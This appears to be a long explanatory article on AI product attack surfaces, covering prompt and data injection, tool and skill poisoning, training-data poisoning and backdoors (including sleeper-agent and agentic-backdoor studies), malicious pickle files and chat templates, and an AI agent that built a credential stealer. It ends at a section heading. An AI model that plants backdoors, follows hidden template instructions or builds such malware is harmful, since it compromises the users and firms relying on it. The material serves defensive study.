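# The attack surface of AI products beyond prompt injection, and what attackers are likely to exploit next

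## What an AI product is made of and where it can be attacked

The attack surface of an AI product is the set of points where an attacker can put something into it, take something out of it, or change how it behaves. The model is the trained program that turns text or images into an answer. The product also includes the model's training data, the files that hold its weights (the numbers it learned in training), the software that runs it, the code packages that software depends on, the tools the model can call, its memory, the keys it uses, and often other AI systems that send it messages. An attacker can target any of these parts, and many of the attacks involve no prompt.

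The best-known attack is prompt injection, in which someone puts text where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how autonomous systems fail, traces this to a basic weakness of current language models, which do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text.

Some of the vocabulary comes from ordinary computer security. The definition of attack surface above follows the *attack surface* entry in the public glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *vulnerability* entry defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, its procedures, its controls or its implementation that somebody could exploit. An exploit is the technique that makes use of the weakness. IADC Lexicon's *Incident Management*, a page of definitions from published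 standards, describes it as a way to breach a system's security in violation of policy. A wide attack surface has many places to look for vulnerabilities, but that doesn't by itself mean it has many vulnerabilities.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's guide to attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines an agent roughly as software that takes actions of its own towards a goal somebody else has set. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) narrows this to systems built around a language model that keep information from one turn to the next, make plans, and change things through tools or messages to other agents. Keeping information matters for security because an attacker can plant content in what the agent stores.

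### A support assistant and its trust boundaries

Pellow Lamps, an invented online shop, runs a support assistant. A customer writes that her lamp came with the wrong plug. The assistant reads the email, looks up the order in the customer database, notes in its memory that she lives in Ireland, and replies. If the product page listed the wrong plug, the assistant also corrects the page in the shop's code repository. When a parcel is late, it exchanges messages with an agent that the courier runs.

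Each of these steps needs a model. The assistant reaches its models through a gateway, which is software that routes the firm's requests to several providers and holds the keys for them. The assistant sends hard questions to commercial models and sorts the inbox with a small model that Pellow downloaded from a public site, trained further on old support tickets, and runs on its own server. It finds its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to find and call outside tools. An employee has also added a refunds "skill", a folder of instructions and scripts that the agent loads to learn a task.

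A trust boundary is a place where data, code or authority passes between parties that do not fully trust each other. Pellow has at least ten.

| Boundary | What crosses it | What Pellow takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers to the model's input | Emails, attachments, web pages | Text from outside will not steer the assistant |
| Training data to the small model | Web text, old tickets | Nobody planted anything in it |
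| Public model site to Pellow's server | The model file | The file holds only a model, and the model behaves as advertised |
| Package registry to the gateway | Code and updates | The maintainers still control their accounts |
| Network to the model server | Requests | The serving software copes with hostile ones |
| Tool and skill publishers to the assistant | Descriptions, instructions, scripts, results | Each tool does what its description states |
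| Assistant to database and repository | Queries, edits, access tokens | Its permissions fit the job |
| Memory to a later session | Notes and stored documents | Last month's notes are true |
| Gateway to model providers | Customer data, keys | Nobody else has the keys |
| Courier's agent to the assistant | Messages | The sender is genuine and still under the courier's control |

These call for different kinds of attackers. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes five: an outsider who talks to the system, someone who controls content it will fetch, someone who corrupts a component it depends on, an insider, and someone who has taken over a service it uses. The last three can attack the system without fooling the model.

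Security engineers use the term trusted computing base for the parts of a system whose compromise undermines everything else, and researchers disagree about whether it should include the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the model's weights, along with the developer's standing instructions, the stored secrets and the software that confines the tools, even though they also want the model's output treated like code from an untrusted source. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, leaves the model out. It treats the model like a program running on an operating system. The model may request anything, and a separate checker permits or refuses each request according to a written policy.

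For Pellow, the difference appears if someone tampers with the downloaded model. Under the stricter design, a corrupted model still can't export the customer database because the checker blocks the export. That design looks like the better goal, but it needs a policy that states what the assistant may do for each task, and the position paper lists reliably deriving such policies from everyday language as an unsolved problem.

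### Telling the other attacks from prompt injection

Three kinds of attack work through the model's input. Prompt injection exploits the way an application combines untrusted input with a prompt that a more trusted party wrote. In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get around the model's restrictions. An adversarial example is an input, often an image, altered to make a model err. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that vision systems mistook for speed limit signs.

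Another attack is prompt injection under a different name if it would fail against a model that could tell instructions from data perfectly. Jailbreaks and adversarial examples have to be set aside before applying this test. A jailbreak is a real instruction from a real user, so perfect separation wouldn't stop it. Such a model is hypothetical, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data.

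Suppose an attacker steals the account of a programmer who maintains a package inside Pellow's gateway, and publishes an update that copies the provider keys when the gateway starts. This attack is beyond prompt injection because it doesn't depend on a model reading anything. It would work even if Pellow's model never followed instructions found in data. An email asking the assistant to forward the last ten orders to a stranger is prompt injection, because such a model would ignore the request.

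A poisoned tool description is harder to classify as data or instructions, because an agent has to read it to know when and how to use the tool. Suppose an attacker publishes an order-lookup tool and writes in its description that the agent must first hand over a confidential file. If descriptions count as data, the perfect model ignores the demand. But agents are supposed to follow descriptions, at least on how to use the tool, and if descriptions count as instructions, the attacker has issued a valid one through a channel that Pellow itself opened. Even if descriptions count as data, the attacker can still lie in the description about what the tool does, or write the tool's code to keep a copy of every order it handles.

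Researchers who have classified this case mostly put it outside prompt injection. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, lists one such attack under tools because it succeeds by manipulating the tool's interface. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, which draws on a year of the company's own test attacks, has a category for supply chain compromises in which the harmful part is plain-language instructions and no program file changes. Classifying the case separately seems right in practice because, although the wording may be injection, Pellow's remedy would be to control who can publish or alter the tools it uses.

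The test also excludes some attacks that their discoverers would class as prompt injection. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that forge data instead of commands. In one, the attacker writes an email whose body imitates the punctuation that separates one message from the next. The mail software treats those characters as ordinary text, but the model infers structure from what is likely, so it may see a second email from a trusted colleague, even when the imitation is inexact.

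Choi and colleagues divide the model's input into instructions I, trusted data T (such as an email's sender field, which the mail system fills in) and untrusted data U (such as the email's body). The attacker can write only to U. In ordinary injection, the model treats the attacker's text as part of I and abandons the user's task. In data injection, it treats the text as part of T and continues the user's task using forged facts. Against the strongest agent defences they tried, ordinary injection succeeded between 0.0% and 0.7% of the time, while data injection succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. Those defences are meant to keep data from being treated as instructions, but data injection passes off untrusted data as trusted data. Choi and colleagues still class it as a form of indirect prompt injection, which is reasonable because it arrives through outside content.

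### How researchers divide the field

The November 2026 review by Truong-Le and colleagues is the closest thing to a census. They screened 186 sources, kept 98, and extracted 284 distinct attacks, which they sorted into eight classes by mechanism. The examples from Pellow are illustrations, not from the review.

| Class | Attacks | Share | Sources | What it could look like at Pellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
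| Tools, MCP and actions | 70 | 24.65% | 21 | A tool description misleads the assistant |
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 | 20.07% | 38 | A customer's email gives orders |
| Skills and supply chain | 51 | 17.96% | 17 | The refunds skill contains a hostile script |
| Memory and document stores | 34 | 11.97% | 21 | A false note resurfaces weeks later |
| Computer-use and coding agents | 24 | 8.45% | 10 | The assistant runs a harmful command while editing code |
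| Backdoors (hidden behaviour that waits for a trigger) | 19 | 6.69% | 14 | A code word changes how the small model sorts mail |
| Several agents together | 18 | 6.34% | 12 | The courier's agent passes on a bad instruction |
| Goals, tasks and planning | 11 | 3.87% | 4 | Harmless-looking steps add up to a harmful job |

Truong-Le and colleagues warn that these shares reflect what researchers have written about, not how often attacks happen or how much harm they do. The counting rules also lower the prompt-injection figure, because malicious instructions that arrive by web page, email or document can all count as a single attack if they exploit the same confusion. Prompt injection appears in 38 of the 98 sources, far more than any other class, but yields only one and a half distinct attacks per source, compared with more than three for tools.

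The boundaries between attacks were also hard to draw consistently. Before reconciling their work, the two coders had 367 separate attack records between them, and only 164 appeared in both sets. When both had recorded and classified the same attack, they chose the same class 79% of the time. That much disagreement probably isn't enough to change the ranking of the large classes above the small ones, but it might be enough to erase the gap of 13 attacks between tools and prompt injection.

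Not all of the 80% of attacks outside the prompt-injection class would defeat a model that separated instructions perfectly. Truong-Le and colleagues report that the most common combination of entry point and trigger, with 33 attacks, is text in a tool description that takes effect when the agent picks or calls the tool. The mixed case above is therefore about as typical as anything in the collection. Another 22 attacks enter through a skill's files and take effect when code runs, and the model's reading ability matters much less for these.

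Chu sorts by component instead, on the argument that a defender needs to know where to put a control. The survey covers 116 papers and splits an agent into seven layers, each with something that it takes on trust:

- Foundation: the trained weights and the safety training in them.
- Cognitive: the agent's own reasoning and plans.
- Memory: whatever the agent retrieves from storage.
- Tool execution: tool results, accepted as facts about the world.
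- Coordination: messages from other agents, accepted because of the sender's role.
- Ecosystem: installed packages, tools and models.
- Governance: the logs, which people assume give a faithful record of what the agent intended.

Chu also sorts attacks by how long they lie dormant, and offers a short proof that a defence at one layer doesn't help at another. If a defence inspects only its own layer and an attack places its harmful content only in a different layer, the defence receives the same input with or without the attack, so it can't detect the attack. The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on those assumptions. A scan of Pellow's email won't reveal a tampered model file, but a false note in the assistant's memory may well have arrived by email, where the scan could have caught it. Chu accepts that dangerous attacks often cross several layers. One person sorted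 all the papers into layers, with no second coder to compare against.

The two schemes classify the same events differently. The hostile customer email is prompt injection in Truong-Le and colleagues' scheme but a tool-execution attack in Chu's, because it reaches the model as the output of a mail tool. The poisoned tool description falls under "tools" in Truong-Le and colleagues' scheme and under "ecosystem" in Chu's. A statement like "a quarter of attacks target tools" therefore means little unless you know which scheme it uses.

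Practitioners mostly work from two top-ten lists by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit. OWASP (2025) released the list for agents in December of that year. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, gives the ten risks as hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities, supply-chain weaknesses, code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, misplaced human trust and rogue agents. The 2026 list for language-model applications starts with prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency (more power to act than a system needs), supply-chain weaknesses and poisoned data or models, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

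Prompt injection ranks first on OWASP's list of LLM risks for the third year running, despite relatively few recorded incidents (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). The 2026 edition is the first to weigh practitioners' rankings against a large body of incident data. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that backs the list, says expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly on the risk of excessive agency.

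## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers in models

Data poisoning means planting material in the data an AI system learns from or looks up, so that the system later misbehaves. The earliest opportunity is during training, when attackers usually try to create a backdoor that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears in the input. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors from malicious programs hidden in model files. A malware scanner can look for such programs, but a backdoor is an association stored in the weights, with no code to find. Backdoors also fall outside prompt injection, because the trigger needn't be an instruction.

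### How the material gets in

An attacker can plant material at any stage of a language model's training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, mostly web pages. In fine-tuning, it learns from examples of good answers. Many developers then collect ratings of the model's answers and train it towards answers that score well.

Pretraining data is the easiest to reach, because anyone can publish on the web. Getting a particular page into a particular dataset is harder, and for years most researchers assumed that an attacker could do it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed a way. The makers of many large image collections published only a list of web addresses, so each user had to download the pictures afresh. Some of the domains had since expired, and whoever bought them could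 decide what later users received. Controlling 0.01% of the images in either of two popular collections would have cost $60. When Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of one collection, 0.00025% of the total, the resulting model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time.

Wikipedia had a different weakness, because developers train on periodic snapshots of it. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of every dataset they had studied, and six of the ten image collections adopted integrity checks, which compare each download with a fingerprint of the original.

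Fine-tuning data is smaller and usually private, so the attacker needs an insider, a contractor, or a source that the developer wrongly treats as safe. Pellow's small model was trained on old support tickets, which anyone could add to by emailing the shop. The attacker may not need many poisoned examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 100 poisoned examples made a model treat arbitrary phrases as negative, and another that planted a backdoor through the ratings used in training.

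### How training ties a trigger to a behaviour

Training adjusts a model's weights so that its predictions fit the training text better. If a rare phrase always comes just before the behaviour the attacker wants, learning to link the two improves the fit. Clean data hardly ever contains the phrase, so it does almost nothing to weaken the link.

Ordinary tests also miss the backdoor because they don't include the trigger. Without it, the model behaves normally even over a thousand questions, and its benchmark scores barely change.

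Triggers vary a lot. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models with triggers that include the word "pls", a sentence giving the year, prompts written in Gen-Z slang, and any discussion of a particular famous person. If the trigger is a nonsense string, the attacker must type it or leave it on a page that the model will read. If it is a topic or a date, ordinary use will supply it sooner or later, but the attacker has less control over when the backdoor fires.

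### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how a fixed number of poisoned documents affects models of different sizes. Researchers had previously measured poison as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger models would be safer because they train on more text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights), with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. Each poisoned document started as normal text and turned to gibberish after a trigger phrase.

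The measure of success was perplexity, roughly how hard a text is to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant that the output had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (the word-sized pieces of text a model reads), so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens, and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion.

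The attack took 250 documents in both the small model and the large one. Matching the small model's percentage of poisoned documents would have taken about 5,400 in the large model, and over 300,000 in a model trained on 15 trillion text tokens. If the number stays at 250 as training data grows, attackers need no more documents, while developers collect text from more pages where someone could plant them. But the largest run used 260 billion text tokens, so extending the result to 15 trillion is a guess.

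The same pattern held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The backdoor in the pretraining attack only made models produce gibberish or, in a second experiment, switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues chose these behaviours partly because they appear without further training, so the models never went through the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. They state that they did not demonstrate an attack from start to finish. More pretraining on clean text also slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

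### Whether backdoors survive later training

Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment, by Hubinger and colleagues in 2024, had already suggested that backdoors could survive safety training. The researchers deliberately trained backdoors into models, and the backdoors persisted through standard safety methods: fine-tuning on good examples, training on ratings, and adversarial training, which seeks out bad behaviour and trains against it. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safer than they were. However, an outsider who can only plant a few web pages lacks the full control over training that these researchers had when they inserted the backdoors.

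Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested the outsider's version of the attack. They poisoned only the 100 billion tokens of pretraining text, then used clean data to train each model into an agent that works at a command line. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run a program from the attacker's address. The attacker could change that program at any time without modifying the model again.

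The table gives the share of prompts on which the finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts, with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file path containing a company's name | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| A rare string planted in the task | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The file path is the more worrying trigger because it worked better and because the victim's own computer supplies it, so the attacker doesn't have to deliver the trigger. Ordinary tests also failed to reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one, and without the trigger the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

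Counting the attack as a success if any of 32 attempts works makes sense for an attacker who expects many users, but it overstates the risk in a single use. The attack also needed a lot of poisoned data.

Poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data took about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string as the trigger, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Hu and colleagues did not test the file-path trigger with that few documents. So 250 documents may be enough to make a model produce gibberish, but making a finished agent take an action useful to an attacker seems to require far more.

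Attack success rose with model size, and Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend after fine-tuning in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They planted preferences, such as Citroën over Renault, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, pretrained models of every size moved about 20 percentage points towards the favoured brand. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of that shift and the largest kept 2.6.

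The form of the poison may explain the difference. Graf and colleagues planted questions with slanted answers, which resemble the conversations that a developer later trains on. Hu and colleagues got their best results from documents that stated the trigger's rule as a fact in ordinary prose. When they planted imitation conversations instead, the file-path trigger's success rate fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. They suspect that clean fine-tuning overwrites a response pattern more easily than a belief. If that's right, the developer's later training protects much less against planted statements of fact than against planted conversations.

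An attacker who can reach the fine-tuning stage has an easier job, because less training on clean data follows. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), backdoors of this kind make agents send out stored user data through their own tools.

### Traits passed through generated data

Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write only number sequences. They filtered the sequences and fine-tuned a "student" model on them, and the student came to prefer owls. Broader bad behaviour also transferred this way. The transfer worked only when teacher and student shared a base model. Cloud and colleagues also proved that one small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher if both start from the same weights.

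Researchers dispute how robust this effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that in open-weight models it appeared only with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. It vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers under the standing instructions it had trained with, but in only 12.9% without them. Before training, the figure was 8.9%. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so the researchers could not check whether the same explanation holds for its models.

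In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that doesn't require the teacher and student models to share a base model. They instructed a teacher model to favour, say, the United Kingdom while giving short answers to everyday questions, then removed every answer that seemed to show the preference. Student models from other families still picked it up from the remaining answers. None of the 11 defences applied to the data reliably stopped this, even when another model paraphrased every answer or a judge model was told exactly how the attack worked.

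But the main experiments used fully poisoned datasets, and the percentage of poisoned examples did matter, since 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the reverse. Somebody who slips a few documents into a large collection would gain little from this method, so the more plausible attacker is a supplier who provides most of a fine-tuning dataset.

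### Finding and removing a backdoor

Pellow has the weights of its downloaded model but not the original training data, so it would have to look for a backdoor in the model itself. Microsoft's scanner is designed for this case. It first gets the model to reproduce memorised training text, because backdoored models tend to leak the examples used to poison them. It then picks out suspicious strings and scores each one. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make the output suddenly predictable, and fragments of the trigger often activate the backdoor too.

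The scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoors gave a fixed response, with no false alarms among 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It does worse when there is no fixed string to find. In a test described in *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a trigger scanner flagged none of 18 models whose poison took effect whenever the user asked for a certain kind of task. Memorised text can also be scarce. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 random samples from a model with a Harry Potter backdoor was related to the backdoor.

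Hughes and colleagues also told the defender what bad behaviour to look for. Automated searches for inputs that provoke it kept finding ordinary jailbreaks instead of the trigger. Trying candidate words one by one did find the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had included the trigger in their list of about 24,000 candidates, and a real defender couldn't be sure of having it on theirs. Their more useful finding may be that poisoned models often became easy to jailbreak in general, which is a warning sign even if the defender never finds the trigger.

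The newest approach looks for the trigger in the model's weights, without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, and in 10 of 12 where the attacker had retrained some layers to hide the traces. The two models tested were small by current standards, and the triggers were phrases, so topic triggers remain an open problem for this approach too.

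Removing a backdoor is less certain than detecting one. Training on clean data weakens some backdoors, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a form of adversarial training, applied to the model's internal activity, that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. Hu and colleagues emphasize controlling what the agent can do more. Whatever the trigger, the agent still has to issue a command, which a sandbox or a separate check can stop.

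### Whether it works outside the laboratory

A real attacker first has to get past the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments posted on other people's websites. They simulated posts on pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text in open training datasets. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these rates gives each attempt about a 0.13% chance of getting through.

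At that rate, getting 250 documents into the data takes roughly 190,000 attempts, which automated posting could manage. The 500,000 documents that Hu and colleagues used would take almost 400 million. Advertisements failed completely because their text never appeared in the text extracted from the page. Having a model rewrite web text before training, as some developers do, removed gibberish-style poison but kept about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. These figures come from one openly published set of filters. Commercial developers may filter differently, and an attacker who owns popular websites might do much better than one who posts comments.

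The attacker also gets no feedback for months. Nobody outside the company can see which pages went into a commercial model or adjust the poison during training. Once the model is public, the attacker can type in the trigger to check whether the poison worked. Open datasets make the attack easier because anyone can run the published filters on a draft of the poisoned text beforehand.

The best-documented real attempt is propaganda and involves no trigger. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of articles, with few human readers in mind. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) covered the report, but despite the headline, the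 NewsGuard passage it quotes is about the data that chatbots retrieve. A chatbot that looks up a Pravda page during a conversation can repeat its claims even if its training data was clean.

*LLMs grooming or data voids* (2025), published by Harvard's Shorenstein Center, tested four popular chatbots and found little evidence of deliberate grooming. The alternative explanation, data voids, is that chatbots fall back on such sites when reliable sources haven't covered a subject. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found the network's content in Common Crawl, along with what it calls further signs that models had taken it in. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network means to influence language models. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, July 2026) reported that Google's Gemini and other chatbots had cited such material, but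 live search would explain those citations at least as well as training would.

So there is good evidence that somebody is trying to poison training data, and that the material reaches a common source of it. There is much less evidence that the material changed a model's weights enough to affect its answers. There also seems to be no public record of a confirmed attack that put a backdoor with a trigger in a widely used model. Carlini and colleagues searched one image collection for signs that anyone had used their domain-buying attack, and the only match was a speculator serving advertisements. That is only mildly reassuring, because a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet would leave very little to find.

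## Malicious code in model files

A backdoor in the weights has no effect until somebody uses the model, but a malicious model file can do damage while the computer is still opening it, because some model downloads include code that the computer runs. If Pellow's small model had come with malicious code, it would have run on Pellow's server, with the server's access, before the model sorted any email.

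Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, hosts millions of them, and anyone can upload one. A repository there is a folder that may hold the weights, a configuration file, Python scripts and a template for formatting conversations, all of which attackers have used.

### Files that run code when opened

Pickle is Python's built-in way to save an object to a file and rebuild it later. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng et al., 2025) traces pickle's popularity for storing models to 2018, when PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running them, adopted it.

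A pickle file is a list of small instructions. Python works through them in order, keeps half-built objects on a stack, and returns whatever is on top at the end. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, pick out three operations that an attacker can abuse:

- Import fetches a function or class from the software on the user's computer.
- Invoke calls it.
- Alter changes an object that already exists.

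Harmless models need these operations too. A file might import the class that represents one layer of the model, then call it to build the layer. A malicious file imports the function that runs operating-system commands and calls it with the attacker's command. The command runs as soon as Python reaches that instruction, and the rest of the file can still build a working model.

Safer formats exist, but Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The most popular of these files had 7.2 million downloads a month. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so Pellow would lose some reputable models if it refused every pickle file.

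### Repositories that bring their own code

A model with an unusual design may need Python code that the standard libraries lack. Its repository can include that code, with a line in the configuration file that points to it. Hugging Face's loading library, transformers, runs such code only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. With the option on, the code runs before the library reads any weights, so the format of the weights makes no difference.

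An attacker can also ask people to run a script. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer (2026) found a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter release on Hugging Face, with a nearly identical description and a loading script that fetched a password-stealing program on Windows machines. It was among the site's top trending repositories. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* gives a count of more than 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, which HiddenLayer thought was "almost certainly artificially inflated". A high download count is therefore poor evidence of a model's safety or of how many people an attack reached.

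### Chat templates

A language model reads one continuous stretch of text. Before each reply, the chat template combines the standing instructions, the earlier messages and the new question into that text, and marks where each begins. The template is a small program that comes with the model and is written in a templating language called Jinja.

Some malicious templates try to break out of Jinja and run commands on the computer. Many programs block this by running templates in a restricted environment. Other malicious templates use only ordinary features of the language to add text hidden from the user to the conversation, and the restrictions don't stop them.

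Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on 26 November 2026 and found five that used this method (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). All five were in GGUF, a format for running models on one's own computer. Three came from the account timdedid. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), whenever the user typed "What is", the templates in these three instructed any coding agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

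The other two came from an account called Mir2k, which had attached a Windows remote access trojan (a program that gives an outsider control of the computer) to the end of each file. Software that loads GGUF files never reads past the weights, so the trojan did not run. On 26 November, Mir2k changed the templates so that the models began every answer with a command. A user who copied and ran it would unpack and start the trojan.

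The five models had 2,428 downloads between them by the next day, 1,946 of them from Mir2k. The number of infected computers could be far lower, because copies downloaded before the change had the trojan but not the template that would activate it, and the user still had to run the command. Five repositories out of millions is also a tiny share, though the scan would have missed anything that Hugging Face had already taken down. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Hugging Face later disabled all five, but a copy of one stayed up on Ollama, another source of local models.

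Hidden template text resembles prompt injection, but it would work even on a model that perfectly separated instructions from data. The template determines which text counts as an instruction, so whoever writes it can add instructions that such a model would accept as genuine.

### The fake Llama model of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 a new Hugging Face account published "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", named to look like a version of Meta's small Llama model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a report on the repository by JFrog, a software security company. The repository combined all three routes. Its configuration file pointed to malicious Python scripts, two pickle files carried the same code, and the chat template contained code meant to break out of Jinja.

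The code was a credential stealer that collected the server's environment variables, which often contain passwords and keys, and any token for controlling the server's cluster. It then uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, so the attacker needed no separate server to receive them. A company monitoring its network would have seen traffic to a site that its model servers normally visit.

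An AI agent built the stealer and, fourteen seconds after the upload, tested it on the same machine. The test posted the agent's own OpenAI key, database password and task list to the internet. JFrog concluded from these, with high confidence, that the agent was part of ARTEX. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) describes ARTEX as an open-source system, released in July 2026, whose agents carry out a whole test attack on a network with little human help. ARTEX works with whichever language model its operator connects, in this case GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

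The account then uploaded nine malformed repositories that tested how another loader behaved. Five hours after the first model, the attacker published "mistral-7b-utterance" under a new account name. This repository contained only the files that make a loader run the attacker's code, with no weights. It had no pickle files for scanners to inspect, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The code also looked for folders and settings that seem to belong to a particular model-serving platform.

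Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day: the two fake models, the nine test uploads, and two meant to receive stolen data. JFrog found no sign that a real victim's data had arrived. The attack failed, and current default settings would have blocked most of it. It is more worrying that whoever ran the account needed only an afternoon to get from a clumsy first attempt to a version that drew no warning.

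### Taking over a trusted name

Programs usually fetch a model from an address made up of an account name and a model name. They get whatever the account's current holder has published there, and the holder can change.

Suppose a small laboratory made Pellow's model and later closed its account. If the site lets someone else register the old account name, the new owner can publish a different model under the old model's name. The next time Pellow's server fetches the model, it gets the new owner's files. The new owner doesn't have to break into anything or persuade Pellow to choose a new model. The expired web domains behind image datasets have the same weakness.

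A renamed account can be harder to notice. A site may forward the old address to the new one so that existing projects keep working, which gives their owners no reason to update the address. If someone else claims the old name and creates a model with the old title, the forwarding stops and the projects fetch the stranger's version. A site can prevent both kinds of takeover by never releasing a used name. Users can protect themselves by keeping their own copy or by requesting an exact version.

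### What safe formats leave open

The safetensors format stores only arrays of numbers and a description of their shapes, so opening a file doesn't run code from it. Düzgün points out that the safetensors loader also rejects a file if the declared arrays don't fill it exactly, which rules out Mir2k's trick of appending a program.

But safetensors protects only the weights file. The repository's configuration can still point to Python code, and the chat template is in a separate text file. JFrog's model had no weights for the format to protect. Safetensors also does not prevent backdoors in the weights themselves.

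Since version 2.6, PyTorch's default "weights-only" loader for pickle files has refused any function that isn't on a short approved list. This would have blocked the pickles in the fake Llama model. But restricted loaders also refuse many models that people want. Qin and colleagues cite a test in which one such loader, PickleBall, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) notes that some legitimate publishers tell users to turn the PyTorch protection off. An attacker who gives the same instruction therefore doesn't look unusual.

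### How much scanners miss

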